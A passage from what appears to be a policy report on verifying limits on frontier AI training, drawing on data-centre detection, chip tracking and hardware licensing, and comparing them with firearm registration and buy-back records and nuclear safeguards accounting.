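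The 10 MW figure depends on a single public test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Detection may also be harder in practice than in the test, because recognising a data centre in an image is easier than knowing which part of a country to photograph.

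Researchers who map data centres from public sources are more cautious. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many data centres under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing. The 40 MW run is in this range. Clymer's program would probably recognise the building that housed it, but only if someone gave the program an image of that building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as an independent check on public listings, which vary in completeness and accuracy.

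Images also give only a rough idea of capacity. Estimates based on cooling equipment can be wrong by a factor of two, according to TechSpot. A site that appears to have a capacity of 40 MW could therefore have anywhere from 20 to 80 MW, so an inspector couldn't tell from the image whether a 100-day run there would stay below 10^26 operations.

Electricity records have a similar problem. A data centre uses a large, steady amount of power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An authority that relies on utility records needs the utility's cooperation. A state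 can also generate its own power off the grid, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends monitoring that too.

Even an accurate method produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose one of 1,000 large sites is illegal, and a method flags 95% of illegal sites and wrongly flags 5% of lawful ones. It will flag about 50 lawful sites, so a flagged site has only about a 2% chance of being illegal. Among 20,000 smaller sites, it would wrongly flag about 1,000. These error rates are illustrative, but false alarms are why images and power records are better for choosing where to inspect than for proving a violation.

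*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images with visits to suspect sites. It also suggests borrowing a practice from nuclear inspections, which is to compare a building with its declared design to rule out hidden rooms.

### Chip and purchase records

Authorities can also monitor AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, and suggests controlling how AI hardware moves or modifying its design. The supply chain depends on a few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would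 need to search for hidden chips only once, when the rule took effect.

That first search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the buildings housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these 4.5 million chips too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. One million H100s could do more than 30 training runs of 10^26 operations at the same time. A million chips is an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, because no single owner is likely to have them all.

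Concentrated ownership makes detection easier. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But these companies rent much of it to others, so an inspector would need their customer records to find out who uses it. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal its users.

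Records are least reliable where controls give people a reason to falsify them. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that more than twice as much computing power has been smuggled to China as indictments and press reports document. The question of how much computing power China has in total "remains unanswered", according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

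A developer might spread a training run over many small sites, which makes physical detection harder but leaves a larger financial trail. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B under the draft treaty's limits would cost about $441 million. At 10^26 operations, the cost would be several billion dollars. The paper recommends auditing organisations suspected of undisclosed purchases, much as banking investigators look for large payments split into small ones.

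Decentralised training has also lagged well behind ordinary training so far. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 post on the writer Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. Alexander cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Nobody could recruit that many devices in secret, but better decentralised training methods would reduce the number needed.

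### Employees and interviews

People can reveal a project that leaves few physical traces. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even if a developer split its work among small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence, which includes spies, accidental leaks and interviews by international officials, as highly feasible within a year. It claims only that such sources could add confidence that no secret project exists, not that they could prove it.

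Koopmanschap and Barten point out that leaks are less likely from small sites because they employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. Even a large staff may leak little in a country that punishes informants severely. A government could also prepare engineers for interviews or refuse to make them available.

Evidence about how well these methods would work is mostly expert judgement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, some of them for finding covert projects. It ranks them by an informal assessment of their drawbacks, such as loss of privacy, and benefits, such as effectiveness against particular violators. An authority could use the ranking to guide spending, but not to calculate the chance of detection.

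Combining detection methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each had a 30% chance of finding a project would together have a 66% chance. But a state that hides a project can try to defeat several methods at once, so the combined chance could be much closer to 30%.

### The odds of finding a covert project

The most specific estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that believes 98.5% of existing AI chips could be tracked down under joint American and Chinese control. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the two countries take over the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. The figure is reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Alexander, who contributed to the scenario.

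AI Futures Project gives an 80% probability that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This estimate assumes that China begins a well-run diversion effort a year before the agreement and that the United States carries out its side competently. It appears in a passage from the group's model, quoted in the online discussion of its *Plan A*.

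If the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count were all H100s, those percentages would amount to about 20,000 to 280,000 chips. It would take 20,000 chips about 143 days to complete a 10^26 run, and 280,000 chips about ten. An agreement could therefore work almost as well as its designers hope and still fail to prevent a secret run at the American threshold.

The scenario relies instead on the hidden project falling behind because it would have much less computing power than the lawful ones. Its best guess is that cutting computing power tenfold makes AI's self-accelerating progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Alexander reports its conclusion that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This protects better against a secret superintelligence than against a secret model that can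 help make a weapon, because such a model might need only one successful training run.

Members of the team that made the estimate had different intuitions about covert projects, and they report that they still have "substantial uncertainty". The estimate depends heavily on the standard of "unambiguous evidence", because a government might suspect a violation long before it could prove one. The estimate does not cover whether the government would act on that suspicion.

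Koopmanschap and Barten also doubt that an authority could ever be certain. They do not rule out that a state could actively conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes a cluster of 29,000, although they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Unlike the AI Futures Project, they give no probability, and they describe active concealment as under-investigated.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, and consider technically sufficient, sets a limit equivalent to a site with only 290 H100s. Such a site would be very hard to find in satellite images, so the treaty would depend on its other sources of information, such as chip records and informants.

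### What inspectors can learn inside a data centre

Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare cover monitoring known sites in more detail than finding hidden ones. An inspector at a known site can count chips, install cameras and measure electricity and network traffic. Working out what the chips are doing is harder, since a company may use the same hardware to train a new model or to run an approved one for its customers.

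An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. The developer keeps copies of the weights from different stages. The inspector chooses a stage at random, runs the declared training steps on trusted hardware and checks whether the result closely matches the next copy. This can expose a false account of a declared run, but it doesn't reveal other work the developer didn't record, so the inspector also needs to know how busy the chips were. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared run, though the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work.

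If these checks left serious doubt, inspectors could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the reliable last resort, so they expect control of known sites to remain workable even at low thresholds. They do not assess whether companies or governments would accept such a shutdown. War on the Rocks cites the nuclear test negotiations as a warning, because the resulting treaty left out underground explosions, the kind that needed intrusive verification.

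### Finding a copy of a model

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive and uses no electricity until someone runs it.

Running the model is only slightly easier to detect than storing it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold the weights. The draft treaty allows up to 16 outside monitored sites. That many would leave some working memory and draw about 22 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. An authority enforcing a possession offence would therefore have to rely on informants, seized computers or the holder's conduct, such as offering the model to customers.

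Guarding a model's original weights is more practical than searching for copies. In the *Plan A* scenario, secure data centres have such slow outside connections that sending the weights out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. Even a connection of about 25 kilobits a second, slower than an old dial-up modem, could send a one-terabyte file in ten years. Such a slow connection might suit a research site, but not a commercial service with many users. Restricting the connection also wouldn't affect copies that had already left.

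### Chips that need a renewable permit

Hardware-based licensing would make a chip's owner return to the authority for a licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, called offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it has a valid cryptographic licence.

In a typical design, the manufacturer gives every chip a unique identity and a way to verify the authority's digital signature. The authority signs a permit that allows that chip to run for a set period or number of operations. The chip checks the signature before it starts work, and a protected meter records how much it has done. A counter that can only go up stops the owner from reusing an old permit. When the permit runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner supplies a new one. The owner can deliver the permit as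 a file, so the chip does not need a permanent internet connection.

If chips needed a permit to run and each permit lasted 30 days, the operator of a secret 100-day training run would have to renew the permits three times, and the authority could refuse to renew them for chips that inspectors couldn't locate. A stolen or diverted chip would stop working when its permit expired, even if nobody found it. But a permit limits how much a chip computes and not what it computes, so the authority would still need other checks to stop a licensed data centre from training an unlicensed model.

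The engineering is unfinished. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report is based on a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, say the protections must withstand physical attacks by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states. This is hard because the owner has the chip for years and can take it to a laboratory. The meter, counter and clock must all resist tampering, and a successful attack on one chip might work on others of the same design. The system must also work with many kinds of chip and network without adding too much cost or delay.

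Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to add licensing through firmware, the low-level software that operates a chip, but they leave open whether outside monitoring could cover every older chip. The system that issues licences would also become a target, because anyone who stole the authority's signing key could approve secret projects. A fault in that system could shut down lawful services across a country.

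O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could expand state surveillance, suppress legitimate activity or expose trade secrets. A basic permit needs only the chip's identity and allowance, so it is much less intrusive than reading the owner's data. But the authority would still learn who was using large amounts of computing power, and could withhold permits for political reasons. Foreign buyers might not want another government to be able to disable their data centres.

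Supporters answer that the system would affect very few people. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and Alexander argues that regulators can leave phones and home computers alone. This answer assumes that dangerous models will continue to need specialised hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that better algorithms and dispersed training could eventually make consumer graphics chips sufficient for such models, and a permit system would then have to cover far more owners or leave those chips uncontrolled.

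## Firearms: what owners did when registration was required

Gun laws provide the best-documented record of what people do when a government tells them to declare something dangerous they already own. In several countries, people already owned large numbers of guns when the law changed and had to decide whether to declare them. Governments rarely knew how many guns there were, so it is often unclear how many owners complied.

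### Licensing the owner and registering the gun

A firearms licence allows a person to own guns and usually requires a background check and some training. Registration links a particular gun to its owner. Canada does both, and the *2024 Commissioner of Firearms Report*, published by the national police force (the RCMP), counts the two separately. Every Canadian gun owner needs a licence, but only certain classes of gun, such as handguns, must be registered. New Zealand licensed owners for decades without registering most rifles and shotguns.

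A list of licence holders shows the police who may own a gun, but not which guns they have. If a government bans a particular model, the police can write to every licensed owner, but they can't tell who has the banned gun, or whether someone who hands in one has kept another. A licence for a whole AI company, like the charters Jayapal proposes, would have the same gap unless the company also had to list its models.

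### Declared guns and unknown totals

After the Sandy Hook school shooting of December 2012, Connecticut widened its ban on assault weapons, which are mostly semi-automatic rifles with certain military-style features. People who already owned one could keep it if they applied for a certificate by the end of 2013. The state police received about 50,000 applications. Early in 2014, the Hartford Courant reported estimates, some from the gun industry, that between 50,000 and 350,000 weapons were still unregistered. Those estimates imply that owners had registered between 13% and 50% of the weapons. About a hundred people applied too late, and the state, which now knew who they were, told them to get rid of their guns.

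New York passed a similar law in January 2013. The state police kept the registration figures secret until a lawsuit forced their release in 2015. The figures showed that 23,847 people had registered 44,485 weapons. The gun industry, which opposed the law, had estimated that New Yorkers owned about a million, so by that estimate about 4% were registered. The true compliance rate was probably higher, because owners could also obey the law by selling a gun out of state or removing the features that made it an assault weapon.

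New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns in April 2019, a month after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, and offered to buy them. By February 2020 owners had handed in or modified 61,332 guns, according to *Cost Estimate of the Firearm Buy-Back Program* (Giswold and Stanton, 2021), a report for Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer. The police had estimated that the country had between 50,000 and 240,000 prohibited guns, according to an opposition party statement published by Scoop. The final count is above the low estimate and about a quarter of the high one. The Fraser Institute's *Trudeau government 'buy back' firearms plan may cost up to $6.7 billion* states that New Zealanders surrendered between a quarter and a third of their prohibited guns, but this is true only if the total was near the high estimate.

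New Zealand's Auditor-General could not work out the take-up rate of the country's gun buyback. 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police, but cost blowout* (2020) quotes the police minister as saying the police had consistently warned that they lacked adequate information. The cost of running the scheme nearly doubled, from NZ$18 million to as much as NZ$35 million.

Australia's buy-back was much larger. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, the country banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns, and the government bought about 640,000 guns. The economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill estimated that this removed about a fifth of all civilian guns. Nobody knows what share of the banned guns their owners gave up, because several states had not registered rifles and shotguns. A national amnesty in 2017 brought in about 57,000 more guns, though not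 all dated from before the ban.

A law passed in 1995 required Canadians to register every rifle and shotgun by 2003. The registry held records of about 7 million when Parliament abolished it in 2012. A survey for the Justice Department in 2000 estimated that Canadians owned 7.9 million guns of all kinds, while critics who worked from import records put the number much higher. Even if the survey was right, these figures don't give a compliance rate, because the registry also included guns sold new after the survey.

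| Scheme | Declared or handed in | Estimated total | Source of the estimate | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, 2013 | About 50,000 | 100,000 to 400,000 | Gun industry and press | 13% to 50% |
| New York, 2013–14 | 44,485 | About 1 million | Gun industry | About 4% |
| New Zealand, 2019 | 61,332 | 50,000 to 240,000 | Police | 26% to over 100% |
| Australia, 1996–97 | About 640,000 | About 3.2 million guns of all kinds | Leigh and Neill | 20% of all guns; share of banned guns unknown |
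| Canada's registry, to 2012 | About 7 million | 7.9 million guns of all kinds in 2000 | Government survey | Not calculable |
| Canada's buy-back from individuals, 2026 | 68,793 | 136,000 to 166,555 | Federal government | 41% to 51% |

### Canada's current buy-back

When Parliament abolished the registry, it also ordered officials to destroy the records. In May 2020 the government banned more than 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms. Owners no longer had to register some of these models, so the government had to estimate how many of the firearms existed.

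Giswold and Stanton obtained a government estimate that the ban affected about 150,000 guns and a firearms industry estimate of about 518,000. The police had records of 108,047 affected guns that were registered, so the estimates differed mainly in how many unregistered guns they included. The government assumed there were 40,000, based on 2012 data plus 25% for market growth. The industry's total implies about 410,000. The industry surveyed importers, and a count of imports does not subtract guns that owners later exported or scrapped. Giswold and Stanton could not fully reconcile the two estimates.

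The government later extended the ban to more than 2,500 makes and models. It opened the buy-back to individuals on 19 January 2026 and gave them until 31 March to declare their guns. It set aside nearly $250 million to pay for an estimated 136,000 guns, according to Global News' *Canada launches compensation program for banned assault-style firearms* (2026).

By 9 June the government had recorded declarations for 68,793 guns, about half of what it had expected. But *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock*, from Juno News, an outlet critical of the programme, cites a later government answer that estimated individuals had owned 166,555 of the banned guns. This lowers the share to 41%. The same answer put the total for individuals and businesses at about 180,000, which leaves only about 13,400 for businesses, but by June businesses had claimed compensation for 74,073. If these figures cover the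 same models, the government underestimated what businesses held by a factor of more than five, and its estimate for individuals may be no more accurate.

The 41% also doesn't measure compliance, because the buy-back was voluntary and owners can still obey the ban by deactivating their guns, exporting them or giving them to the police without payment. They have until 90 days after the Supreme Court of Canada rules on a challenge to the 2020 ban, which it is expected to do in 2027, according to Public Safety Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026). Until that deadline, an amnesty protects owners from prosecution while they take steps to comply.

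The amnesty was originally due to end in April 2022. Western Standard's *Less than half of banned 'assault style' firearms declared* lists later deadlines of October 2023, October 2025 and October 2026, all of which the government postponed. Owners could reasonably conclude that waiting was safe, but those who waited this time have lost their chance of compensation.

Some owners had political reasons for not declaring their guns. Alberta and Saskatchewan passed laws that obstruct the programme. Alberta had 20% of the affected registered guns in Giswold and Stanton's data, but only 11% of the guns declared by the end of March, according to the Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026). British Columbia had 18% of the registered guns and 23% of the declared ones. The comparison is rough because the list of banned models grew between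 the two datasets.

Trust was a further problem. In *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP*, written for the Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, Wilson (2026) urged owners who had already declared their guns to withdraw. Gunn Reid (2026) reported in *Roughly 38,000 gun owners sign up for Liberal confiscation program* that officials tried to reassure owners by saying that the declaration system was "not a registry" and that they would eventually destroy the information.

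Nobody outside the government knows how many guns it has collected. The gun-control group PolySeSouvient (2026) wrote in late November that the programme had ended in October, and that about 8,600 declared guns remained uncollected in Alberta and Saskatchewan. Gunn Reid reports in *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected* that the government had told Parliament a week earlier that it would publish results only when the programme ended.

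### When registration means confessing

Gun owners in Connecticut could register safely because the certificate made their guns legal to keep. Under the US National Firearms Act of 1934, however, registering a gun usually meant admitting to a crime.

The National Firearms Act taxed weapons that Congress associated with gangsters, including machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled shotguns. Anyone who wanted to make one had to tell the Treasury first and supply fingerprints, a photograph and a certificate from the local police chief. Transfers needed similar approval. Anyone who possessed such a weapon also had to register it, unless they had made or acquired it in compliance with these rules. The duty to register therefore fell mainly on people who had broken the rules. To register, they had to give their name and address, say where they kept the gun and disclose any felony conviction.

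A man named Haynes was charged in Texas with knowingly possessing an unregistered firearm. He argued that requiring him to register it violated the Fifth Amendment by forcing him to incriminate himself. The trial court rejected this argument and he pleaded guilty, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction by seven votes to one in *Haynes v. United States* (1968).

The government argued that Haynes's offence was possessing the gun rather than failing to register it. The Court found that the two offences had the same elements, since both required that he had a gun and had not registered it. The government also pointed out that some people, such as those who had found a lost gun, could register without admitting a crime. The Court agreed that such cases existed but called them uncommon. It held that the danger of incrimination was "real and appreciable" for most people who had to register.

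The government then asked the Court to uphold the law but limit how officials could use the information. The Court declined, noting that another tax law required officials to give prosecutors, on request, the names of people who had paid some of the Act's taxes.

The Court left the registration rule in place but held that a valid claim of the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence to a charge of failing to register a gun or of possessing an unregistered one. The government could still punish someone who innocently found a gun and did not register it, but it usually could not use these charges to punish someone who had acquired a gun illegally. It could still prosecute that person for the illegal purchase if it had other evidence to prove it.

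Congress rewrote the law within nine months, as part of the Gun Control Act of 1968, and gave people who already had unregistered weapons 30 days to register them. U.S. Congress (1968) barred prosecutors from using information from these registrations, "directly or indirectly", as evidence against the registrant for earlier or concurrent crimes. This protection, known as use immunity, covered individuals but not companies.

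For later transactions, Congress moved the duty to register from the holder to the supplier. Makers and importers must register each weapon, and a seller must register it to the buyer before handing it over. The buyer supplies fingerprints and a photograph, but doing so makes the purchase lawful. Possessing a weapon that is not registered to you is still a crime, and a person who acquires one illegally cannot register it afterwards.

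In *United States v. Freed* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new version of the law in a case about unregistered hand grenades. A lower court had dismissed the charges, partly because it thought the law still compelled self-incrimination. The defendants argued that registering the grenades federally would expose them to prosecution in California, where grenades were banned. The Court relied on the law's use immunity and on the government's assurance that in practice it did not share the records with other agencies. It also refused to extend the privilege against self-incrimination to crimes a person might later commit with the weapon, because that would protect "a career of crime about to be launched".

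The Court added that prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered. Justice Brennan, who agreed with the result, stressed that prosecutors still had to prove the defendants knew they had grenades. It would be harder to prove that someone who had merely downloaded an open-weight model knew it was a powerful AI system.

The 1968 law also let the Treasury Secretary open further amnesties of up to 90 days each. The first amnesty ran from 2 November to 1 December 1968, and the government has never held another, according to the gun-owners' website The Truth About Guns. Someone who finds an unregistered machine gun in a relative's attic today can give it up but cannot register it.

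### Guns made at home

The 1968 system depends on manufacturers, importers and sellers, and a person who makes a gun at home bypasses all of them. US federal law has long allowed people to make most ordinary guns for their own use without a licence or a serial number. Companies began selling kits of nearly finished parts, which buyers could assemble without a background check.

The Supreme Court's opinion in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) reports that police submitted about 1,600 "ghost guns", home-made guns without serial numbers, to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Some of the rise may reflect better reporting, and these figures count only guns that the police recovered. Attempts to trace these guns to a buyer almost always fail. They also make the total number of guns harder to estimate because they do not appear in import or sales records.

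Regulators can respond by controlling the parts. In *VanDerStok* the Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits as firearms, so sellers must be licensed, mark the parts with serial numbers and check their customers. This works as long as makers need a part that is hard to produce. 3D printers weaken such controls, so some governments have restricted the design files. In 2015 New South Wales made unauthorised possession of digital blueprints for printing guns a crime. Canada's later offence applies only if the holder intends to make or traffic guns. This spares people who have the file out of curiosity or carelessness, but it requires prosecutors to prove intent.

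The 1934 Act defined making a firearm to include "alteration", so a person who shortened a lawful shotgun had made a weapon that needed prior approval. A rule on fine-tuning open-weight models would be similarly hard to enforce, because in both cases the starting material is legal, many people have it, and the change happens in private. Controls on chips, the nearest equivalent to controls on gun parts, would do little to stop fine-tuning.

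### Undeclared guns and crime

Registration rates don't show how many dangerous people are still armed. If the rate is low, most of the undeclared guns may belong to hunters and sport shooters who would never commit a violent crime, and if it is high, the few people who stay silent may be the dangerous ones. New Zealand's opposition complained in a statement published by Scoop that most law-abiding owners had handed in their guns while gangs and criminals had not.

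Pollak, in *Gun-control lobby targets lawful owners as Ottawa withholds buyback results*, cites official Canadian figures for 2024 showing that in 80% of gun homicides with an identified accused, the accused had no valid licence for the class of gun used. This suggests a buy-back aimed at licence holders misses most killers. But the figures do not show where the guns came from, and some may have been stolen or bought from licensed owners.

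Mass shooters also get their guns in different ways. The Christchurch gunman had a firearms licence and bought his guns legally. The man who killed 22 people in Nova Scotia in April 2020, shortly before Canada announced its ban, had no licence and had smuggled most of his guns from the United States. A ban on civilian ownership could have made the Christchurch attack harder, but the Nova Scotia attack was mainly a problem of smuggling.

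Gun deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996 and continued to fall afterwards, and researchers disagree about how much the buy-back contributed. Such effects are harder to study because the total number of guns is uncertain, so nobody can say what share of the most dangerous ones a scheme removed.

### From gun owners to AI developers

An AI ban would also apply to chips and models that people already had. Canada's experience suggests that a government should count these before it decides to ban them, since registered guns there were much easier to count than unregistered ones. A register of large chip clusters and frontier models would be easiest to build while owners have little to fear from declaring them.

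Gun owners may expect registration to lead to a ban. Canadian gun owners who had registered their rifles could later see the government use those records to plan a buy-back. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's plan for permanent oversight gives AI developers similar grounds for suspicion.

The main difference between guns and frontier models is the number of holders. New York could not easily investigate hundreds of thousands of possible violators, and any one of them could go unnoticed among so many. At present, only a few companies can train frontier models, few enough for an inspector to visit them all, and regulators know most of their names.

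Each missing declaration matters more when there are few holders. If one of 20 frontier developers hides a model, the compliance rate is 95%, but the hidden model could be the most capable. Companies, unlike gun owners, also lack the privilege that freed Haynes. A legislature that bans existing models could give executives the kind of use immunity that Congress gave gun owners in 1968, but the 1968 wording would not protect the company itself.

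People who download open-weight models are much more like gun owners. There may be a great many of them, and download counts do not show how many kept the file. A buy-back would work less well, though, because they could hand in the file and keep a copy.

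## Nuclear and radioactive materials: licensed stocks and undeclared programmes

Nuclear regulators know far more about what they control than gun registrars do. Only a few kinds of facility produce weapons-usable material, and inspectors can weigh it. Even so, Iraq and Iran hid nuclear work from visiting inspectors for years. Undercover American investigators have also repeatedly found gaps in the licensing of smaller radioactive sources.

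### Licences for holders, safeguards for states

National regulators license the hospitals, companies and laboratories that hold radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shares licensing with the states. According to the NRC's *Agreement States*, a state that signs an agreement takes over the regulation of certain radioactive material, and the NRC periodically reviews the state's programme. In September 2024, the NRC counted 17,279 materials licences, and the states were responsible for 15,265 of them. Licence holders use the material to treat cancer, sterilise instruments and check welds. Most of it cannot cause a nuclear explosion, but someone could scatter it with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb".

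The second layer is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which nearly every country without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) is the model for the inspection agreements that followed. Under these agreements, a state accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use and runs a national accounting system. Plant operators report to their government, the government reports to the IAEA, and inspectors check the reports against the material. The IAEA cannot impose fines, but its board can report a state to the UN Security Council.

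Safeguards coverage is wide but uneven. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that India, Israel and Pakistan accept safeguards only on particular items, while the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty voluntarily offer selected facilities for safeguards.

States benefit from declaring their uranium because they can keep it, use it and buy more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and since 1992 the main supplier countries have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to other states unless they accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

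### How inspectors account for material

Accounting for nuclear material starts with the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

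The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore need to check materials more often if they can be converted faster.

The operator first divides a plant into areas and measures everything that enters or leaves each one. At the end of a period, usually about a year, it measures what is actually there. The difference between the books and the measurement is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

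MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, the books show 120 kg. If the operator then finds 117 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. Inspectors take their own measurements and assess whether normal measurement error could explain the gap. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

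In a large plant, measurement error can exceed a bomb's worth of material. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% at a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel. If the plant handles 800 kg in a period, that error is 8 kg, which is one "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for roughly the amount needed to make a bomb. If inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would detect a loss of 8 kg only about a quarter of the time. The loss would have to reach about 26 kg for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it. More frequent material balances help because less material passes through in each period.

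Japan's Tokai plant shows how hard it is to explain gaps in plutonium accounts. In January 2003 government scientists reported that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have. Three months later the government cut this to 59 kg, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). It had traced 106 kg to liquid waste, attributed 29 kg to radioactive decay and thought another 12 kg had stuck to discarded fuel tubes. The IAEA endorsed the findings. The remaining 59 kg was less than 1% of the 6.9 tonnes extracted, but more than seven significant quantities. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, describes an earlier 70 kg gap at the site, which officials traced to dust inside fuel production equipment.

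The thresholds are disputed too. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. He estimates that adopting this figure would require inspections about twice as often, which the underfunded IAEA could hardly afford. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current values. A regulator setting a compute threshold would face the same pressure to choose a number it can afford to enforce.

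### Programmes that routine inspections missed

Accounting can show that declared material is missing, but not that a state has declared everything. None of the four cases below first became public through a routine inspection.

| Country | What it hid | For how long | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | About nine years, to 1991 | Defeat in war, a defector and special inspections |
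| Iran | Centrifuge research and the Natanz plant | Research for up to 18 years, the plant for about two | An exiled opposition group, in 2002 |
| Iran | The Fordow plant | At least two years, to 2009 | Western intelligence |
| South Africa | Six nuclear bombs | More than a decade, to 1993 | Its president |

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. But in other buildings there and at other sites, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. Its main method used huge electromagnets. The United States had largely abandoned this technique after the Second World War, so few people were looking for it.

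After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and surrender its nuclear programme. Iraq's first declaration left out its enrichment work. An Iraqi engineer who had fled told American officials about the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq also admitted that it had planned in 1990 to divert its safeguarded reactor fuel to make a bomb.

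The IAEA responded with a reform programme in 1993 and the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept the protocol must also report uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples. The protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran has applied it only for limited periods.

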